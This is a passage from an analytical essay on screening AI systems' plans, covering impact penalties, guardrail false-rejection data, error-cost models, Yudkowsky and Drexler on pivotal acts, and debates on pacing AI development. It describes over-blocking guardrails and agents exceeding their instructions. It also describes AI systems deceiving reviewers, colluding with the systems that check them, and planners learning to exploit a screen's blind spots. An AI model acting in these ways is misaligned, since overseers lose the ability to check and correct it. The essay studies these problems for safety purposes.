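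The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects people to switch it off could gain ability by stopping them. The drawback is that the formula penalizes a great improvement as heavily as a disaster. Suppose there are three side goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. A small repair earns a reward of 1 and lowers one side goal to 9, for a penalty of 1. An ambitious project earns 5 and raises all three side goals to 20. Its penalty is 30, the same as if it had reduced all three to zero.

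With λ at 1, the adjusted rewards are 0.97 for the repair and 4 for the project. With λ at 5, they are 0.83 and 0. The repair overtakes the project when λ is about 4.1. A penalty is more lenient than a guardrail in one respect, since a large enough reward for the main task can outweigh it. But in Turner and colleagues' simple grid worlds, where reaching the goal was worth 1, the agent never reached it when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced the value of every side goal to zero, so the penalty was larger than the reward.

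The penalty can work with just a few side goals. Five random ones were enough in one of the grid-world tests. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random side goal prevented many side effects in larger simulated worlds, with a modest loss of efficiency.

Benefits that designers did not think to reward are a harder problem. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a system running a chemical plant that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People would want the system to do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Lindner and his coauthors concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. But many of a transformative plan's benefits may be indirect effects that nobody included in the original task.

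Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when an AI system is driving on a motorway. And λ is hard to set. Designers usually start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the range of good values can be so narrow that the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

Some people who developed these penalties share the doubts. Victoria Krakovna, who proposed an earlier version, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure of impact probably can't be useful without relying on human values. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner lists as a possible reason that it is unclear how these measures would help people reach a very good future.

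In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language models and adjust λ automatically. Several smaller models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a cautious default. After each step, λ rises if the agent did more harm than a target rate allows, and falls otherwise. They tested the method in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where the default was the option with the fewest ethical violations.

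| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by two-fifths with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. Each average comes from only ten runs, which varied a lot, so the smaller differences may be chance. The method also relies on the assumption that the default does no harm, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for preventing very rare catastrophes.

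### How often working guardrails block useful actions

By 2026 companies were using guardrails on real work, mostly to stop coding agents from deleting files, leaking secrets or exceeding their instructions. Most guardrails use a language model or a trained classifier to judge each action. These guardrails do not calculate probabilities over theories, but they provide direct measurements of false rejection.

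Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for 10,000 real actions by the company's coding agent. A fast first check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. When a slower check reviewed the actions the first had flagged, that fell to 0.4 per cent. But the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent, in a sample of only 52 such actions.

At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 harmless actions if the errors were independent. Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so most errors lead to only a single retry.

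Making a guardrail stricter can greatly increase the number of legitimate actions it blocks. In *Parallax* (2026), a guardrail blocked none of 50 legitimate actions on its default setting, but 18 at maximum security. Fourteen of those errors came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious text, which its developers had applied to ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email. These errors occurred because the classifier was poorly suited to the task, and a better one might avoid most of them without allowing more risk.

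Clearer rules can help a guardrail catch more violations while interrupting fewer harmless actions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to a guardrail's rules. For one model, the share of 252 harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of violations it caught rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent. However, an institution can write such examples only for kinds of action it already understands.

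*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined guardrails meant to detect whether outside text has influenced an agent's action, and found a severe trade-off between flagging harmless actions and missing unauthorised ones. When the researchers set the thresholds so that no harmless action was flagged, the guardrails missed 75 per cent of unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5 per cent with another.

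How much harm a wrongful block does depends on whether the agent can recover. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared guardrails on agents that use software tools for customers. One guardrail blocked at least one action in 24.7 per cent of harmless episodes, though some of those blocks were justified. In 8.1 per cent (101 episodes), it never approved an action that the user had authorised, and all but one of those episodes failed. Another guardrail had no such cases. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs of a guarded coding agent and found that the guardrail improved safety in 129. It also caused the agent to abandon some harmless work in 55, often because the agent gave up after a block when it could have continued with the rest.

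None of these experiments recorded how ambitious an action was, but two findings offer hints. In *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6 per cent of the guardrail's 307 false alarms involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. Ambitious plans may trigger more false alarms if they need such tools more often, but this figure does not show that the guardrail makes errors at a higher rate on sensitive tools. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that one widely used guardrail raised false alarms on 18.39 per cent of safe tasks at the planning stage, compared with 2.68 per cent at the perception stage. Over-blocking was the main reason guarded agents completed fewer safe tasks.

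People also seem to be stricter with plans than with actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the coding agent's plans, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Inattention partly explains the 3 per cent, since paid testers in a related study stopped only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. The 39 per cent may include many plans that users sent back for small changes, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans would have worked.

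## Rejecting transformative AI plans: when it is a cost and when a safeguard

Wrongly rejecting a coding agent's plan usually causes only a delay. Wrongly rejecting a plan that would have cured a disease does far more harm, and approving one that ends in catastrophe could do even more. Whether a strict screen is worth having depends on how these harms compare and how often the screen makes each kind of mistake.

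### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose a share π of an AI system's plans are good, and each would bring a benefit B over the status quo. The rest are disastrous, and each would cause a loss L. A screen wrongly rejects a share r of the good plans and wrongly passes a share a of the disastrous ones. If a rejected plan is worth zero, the average value per proposed plan is

- πB − (1 − π)L for a board that accepts everything,
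- π(1 − r)B − (1 − π)aL for a board that uses the screen,
- 0 for a board that rejects everything.

The screen beats accepting everything when the losses it prevents exceed the benefits it forgoes:

(1 − π)(1 − a)L > πrB.

It beats rejecting everything when the good plans it passes are worth more than the disasters it lets through cost:

π(1 − r)B > (1 − π)aL.

In the invented example below, 95 per cent of plans are good, and each good plan is worth 100. The screen rejects 70 per cent of the good plans and passes 2 per cent of the disastrous ones.

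| Loss from a disastrous plan | Accept everything | Use the screen | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 | 28 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −405 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 50,000 | −2,405 | −21.5 | 0 |

The screen is the best of the three policies when the loss from a disaster is between about 1,360 and 28,500. Below that range, the screen loses more by rejecting good plans than it saves by preventing disasters. Above it, even a 2 per cent miss rate is too high, and the board should reject every plan. Whether the screen is a good safeguard can therefore vary by field, depending on how large the loss from a disaster would be.

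With a loss of 10,000, halving the false rejections would add about 33 points per plan, while halving the missed disasters would add only 5. A board that already has a very strict screen may therefore gain more by reducing false rejections than by making the screen stricter. But this depends on the miss rate actually being 2 per cent. If it were above 5.7 per cent, the screen would be worse than rejecting everything.

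### Numbers that nobody has

Engineers can measure the errors of a coding guardrail because they can check afterwards what each action did. Nobody can yet measure a screen's errors on ambitious plans made by AI systems that plan better than any person.

The share of good plans, π, is uncertain partly because all the plans come from the same system. Nearly all of them may be good if the system's aims match those of its users, but nearly all of its most important plans may be bad if they don't. A figure of 95 per cent for π could then be an average of these two possibilities, and the board would need to know which one it faces.

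The miss rate, a, is probably the hardest to estimate. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that people cannot work out the consequences of a plan by a system that understands the subject better than they do. He adds that such a system could choose its outputs to deceive them. Testers could plant bad plans and count how many the screen catches, but that would only measure how well it catches disasters the testers can think of.

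Even honest experts with strong reasons to be careful can miss a danger. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes two calculations by American nuclear physicists. In 1946 they correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the yield. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Before the test, nobody could have told from the quality of the physicists which calculation to distrust.

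To measure the false rejection rate, r, somebody would have to carry out a sample of rejected plans. That is reasonable for small research grants but not for plans that might be catastrophic. The benefit, B, is also uncertain, since the largest promised benefits should be discounted the most, and the loss, L, depends on whether it includes people not yet born.

### The case for a strict screen

In the example, about 0.35 per cent of the plans that pass are disastrous, so 100 approved plans would have a 30 per cent chance of including at least one disaster. If people could recover from a disaster, the average value per plan would still be a fair guide. If it killed everyone, later successes could not make up for it. Yudkowsky thinks this is the main reason that AI is so dangerous. Scientists normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again, which is impossible if a failure kills everyone.

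Some plans will also be too complicated for reviewers to follow. Drexler's rule that poorly explained plans are "good candidates for rejection" makes sense if the planner could have explained its plan and didn't, but some good plans may be beyond any reviewer. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why cold air came out because the machine relies on physics they did not know. He uses the example to show that people could not foresee what a superhuman plan would do. It also shows how Drexler's rule can reject good plans, since a thirteenth-century board that followed it would have rejected the air conditioner.

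Reviewers can sometimes check a plan without understanding it. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which brings together two years of his essays, predicts that AI systems will increasingly write software together with proofs that a computer can check. This check works however clever the proof's author is, but it shows only that the software meets its specification. For a plan to reorganise an economy, people would first have to specify what counts as success, and the proof's conclusion would be reliable only if its assumptions about the world were true. The Castle Bravo calculation, for example, was wrong because of a false assumption about lithium.

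A transformative plan may also give its sponsor great power. *Liberty by Design* argues that leaders now depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, and a company or government stops working if its staff leave. Automation removes this check, which makes it easier to seize power.

A robustness test can miss this danger. A plan to automate a country's army might meet its targets for cost and reliability in every simulated future, and so pass. The test protects against a seizure of power only if analysts score the distribution of power as an outcome. The people who run the test can also become too powerful. Nielsen makes a similar point about surveillance, which has helped to control dangers ranging from fire to nuclear weapons but gives the people who carry it out power over the people they watch.

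### What rejection costs

The simplest harm from rejecting a plan is that people go without its benefits or get them too late. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Present conditions may also be dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so refusing surgery is not safe either.

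In the error-cost model, a failing status quo raises B and lowers L, because both are measured against what would have happened anyway. If carrying on as now would lose 50 points, a good plan is worth 150 points instead of 100, and a disaster that would have lost 10,000 is 9,950 worse than doing nothing. Each false rejection then loses 50% more, but the screen still beats accepting everything, 32.8 to −355. A bad status quo is therefore a strong reason to reduce false rejections, but in this example it justifies approving everything only if it would lose at least about 590 points, roughly six times what a good plan was originally worth.

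Another cost arises if careful actors refuse a plan and less careful ones go ahead. The developers of Evo 2, a biological AI model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This made the model very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But the developers published the model and its training code, so Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly reverse this protection. He argues more generally that safeguards on one system are unstable when many organisations have reasons to build a version without them.

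The chance that somebody else will carry out a plan is not by itself a reason for a careful institution to approve it. Suppose a rival will carry out the same plan with probability q if the institution refuses. Refusing then avoids only a fraction 1 − q of the possible loss and forgoes only the same fraction of the possible benefit, so the better choice stays the same. A rival changes the answer if it would carry out the plan more dangerously, or if the institution's plan would protect people from what the rival does.

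Making AI safer may not solve the problem of less careful actors. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Selfish actors who care about their own survival would accept a higher risk, because a successful deployment could also save their lives. If safety research brings the risk down to a level they will tolerate, they may launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

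### One drastic act or many defences

Yudkowsky argues that screening cannot solve this problem. He expects five more developers to become able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. A careful developer that builds only weak, safe systems would not stop them. He concludes that somebody would have to use a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, which he calls a pivotal act. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI.

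He believes that no such act is weak enough to be safe, and that people could never check a plan for one before carrying it out. They could foresee all its effects only if the planner were weaker than they are in that field. A strict screen would reject every plan strong enough to end the danger, and a lenient one would pass good and disastrous plans about equally often. In the error-cost model, a board whose screen cannot tell good plans from disastrous ones would always do at least as well by accepting everything or rejecting everything, depending on the stakes.

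This argument does not support a lower pass mark for bold AI plans. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for an enforced worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would amount to rejecting every plan to build it. But the ban is itself a drastic plan with very uncertain results. A board applying a strict robustness test might well reject it, because countries could cheat or the enforcers could become tyrannical.

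Drexler disputes the premise that safety requires one dominant system. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he keeps the separate roles of his open agency model and leaves the choice of plan to people. He thinks that betting on dominance is risky because important unknowns may remain until it is too late to change course. He wants countries to deploy enough defences to make attacking pointless, and to verify that others are not preparing to strike. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people don't need to trust systems smarter than themselves. Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports a similar hope from the researcher davidad, who expects many well-behaved AI systems to prove things to each other and form a coalition against rogue ones.

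The disagreement is partly about collusion. Drexler expects systems with opposing roles, such as planners and critics, to expose each other's faults. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to make deals with each other instead. For example, a system that designs a dangerous machine could promise a share of the gains to the system that checks the design. Nobody can yet test this with systems as capable as those Yudkowsky has in mind.

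Society has protected itself from other dangers in the way Drexler suggests. Nielsen notes that by 2014 the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety measures such as better materials and detection, instead of trying to make matches safe. But he warns that such defences usually develop only as fast as institutions act, and AI could reveal new threats much faster.

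Drexler conceded in 2023 that preventing catastrophe might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* also lists questions his work leaves underexplored, such as how concentrated economic power will become and how the world he describes could fail.

His alternative is also transformative, and a strict enough screen would reject it. But people could test many of its defences separately and revise them, whereas a pivotal act has to work the first time. Some of the benefit might still come only at full scale. A country that gives up some of its weapons while its defences are half-finished could be in more danger than before.

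### Planners that learn what passes

Over time, a screen could change which plans an AI system proposes, because developers can train new versions of a planner on the drafts that pass. Suppose 10 per cent of the planner's drafts are bold, and the screen passes 30 per cent of bold plans and 90 per cent of incremental ones. If each new version reproduces the mix of plans that passed in the last round, the share of bold drafts falls to 3.6 per cent after one round, 1.2 per cent after two and 0.4 per cent after three.

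Meanwhile, the share of all drafts that pass rises from 84 to 90 per cent. It rises only because the planner has learned from the screen to stop proposing bold plans, but managers might take it as a sign that the planner is improving. Relaxing the pass mark later would then have little effect, since few bold plans would reach the reviewers.

A planner trained on the screen's approvals can also learn the screen's mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, so a system trained on their ratings learns those errors along with their preferences. In the earlier example, training on approved plans would cut the disastrous share of drafts from 5 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. That is a great improvement, but the screen would pass all the disastrous plans that remained, so its miss rate would rise from 2 to 100 per cent.

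If the training also rewarded high scores, the share of disastrous plans could grow again. If each disastrous plan caused a loss of 10,000, the plans would do more harm than good on average once that share exceeded 1 per cent. Reviewers would get no warning, because they would score the disastrous plans highly.

Both effects would be weaker if developers used the screen only to choose among drafts, not to train the planner. Choosing one plan from 1,000 gives at most 10 bits of information about what the screen rewards, while training on 1,000 separate verdicts can give up to 1,000 bits. Developers could also keep some reviewers' verdicts out of the training data and require a fixed share of drafts to be bold.

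### Small steps that add up to a transformation

A screen that is strict with large plans and lenient with small ones can still allow a transformation if it arrives in pieces. Suppose a city is handing decisions over to AI systems, and its screen passes any step that transfers no more than 5 per cent of the decisions people still make. After 14 steps people make fewer than half of the original decisions, and after 45 they make fewer than a tenth. Each step is a small change from the status quo at the time, so the city never considers whether to hand over nearly everything, which it would probably have rejected as a single proposal.

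Advanced AI may well arrive gradually, through small advances and deployments by many organisations. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but acknowledges that it may happen this way in practice. Nielsen expects many harms from superintelligence to be side effects of collective progress that nobody can trace to one actor. He also warns that several moderately concerning discoveries can combine into something much worse. A screen that assesses each discovery separately would miss the combined danger, even if every assessment were correct.

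One remedy is to compare each step with a fixed starting point, such as the city's arrangements ten years ago, instead of with present practice. But the starting point gradually becomes less relevant, and the board may block useful changes because of earlier ones that nobody regrets. Reviewing the accumulated changes every few years seems better, provided the city can still reverse them. It may not be able to if the officials who used to make the decisions have left and nobody has learned their work.

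### The dispute over pacing AI

How strictly to screen ambitious plans became a practical question for AI developers in 2026, because they were using AI to help build its successors. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Now that models were capable enough to study, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

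*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws to slow development. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones.

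The waiting period is partly a response to the problem of gradual improvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing AI's part in building new AI as a spectrum. It runs from writing code for filtering data, which models have done for years, to a point where models would build their own successors without any human understanding. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere in between. But if the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might avoid it by making frequent small improvements.

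Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the wait applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic has also taken some steps voluntarily. It will try a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. The company also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Lifland's model, the effect of that six-week delay is only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

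Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Much of his policy disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how quickly extra time would make AI safer.

Bostrom puts that question into a formula. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

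(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and c the rate at which the risk falls. The solution to Bostrom's model is to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + c).

This is a pass mark that depends on the rate of progress. The table applies it to three starting risks.

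| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| Highest acceptable risk at launch | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |

In the model, long waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little while people continue to die, so accepting even an enormous risk is better than waiting.

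Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a sufficiently powerful system exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. In a more detailed model, he often finds it best to pause for months or a few years after building the system but before fully deploying it. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's waiting period comes at a similar point in development but is much shorter.

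The acceptable risks are so high because the model counts only people alive now and assumes success would let them live for centuries. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that in that case even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's 2026 argument accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the paper as general support for faster development. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view, which he would not endorse all things considered but which might be part of a more plausible one. The table is therefore best read as showing what follows if only people alive now matter.

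Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or drive the work to less scrupulous developers. A temporary ban could become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterward could be more sudden and dangerous. He prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But this works only if some developer has a lead, and he judges that any lead is only a few months.

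Others object to leaving these decisions to developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will lead other companies to compete on safety, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is also racing them to superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this by letting the government block models through a defined process. Lifland supports that power. He expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
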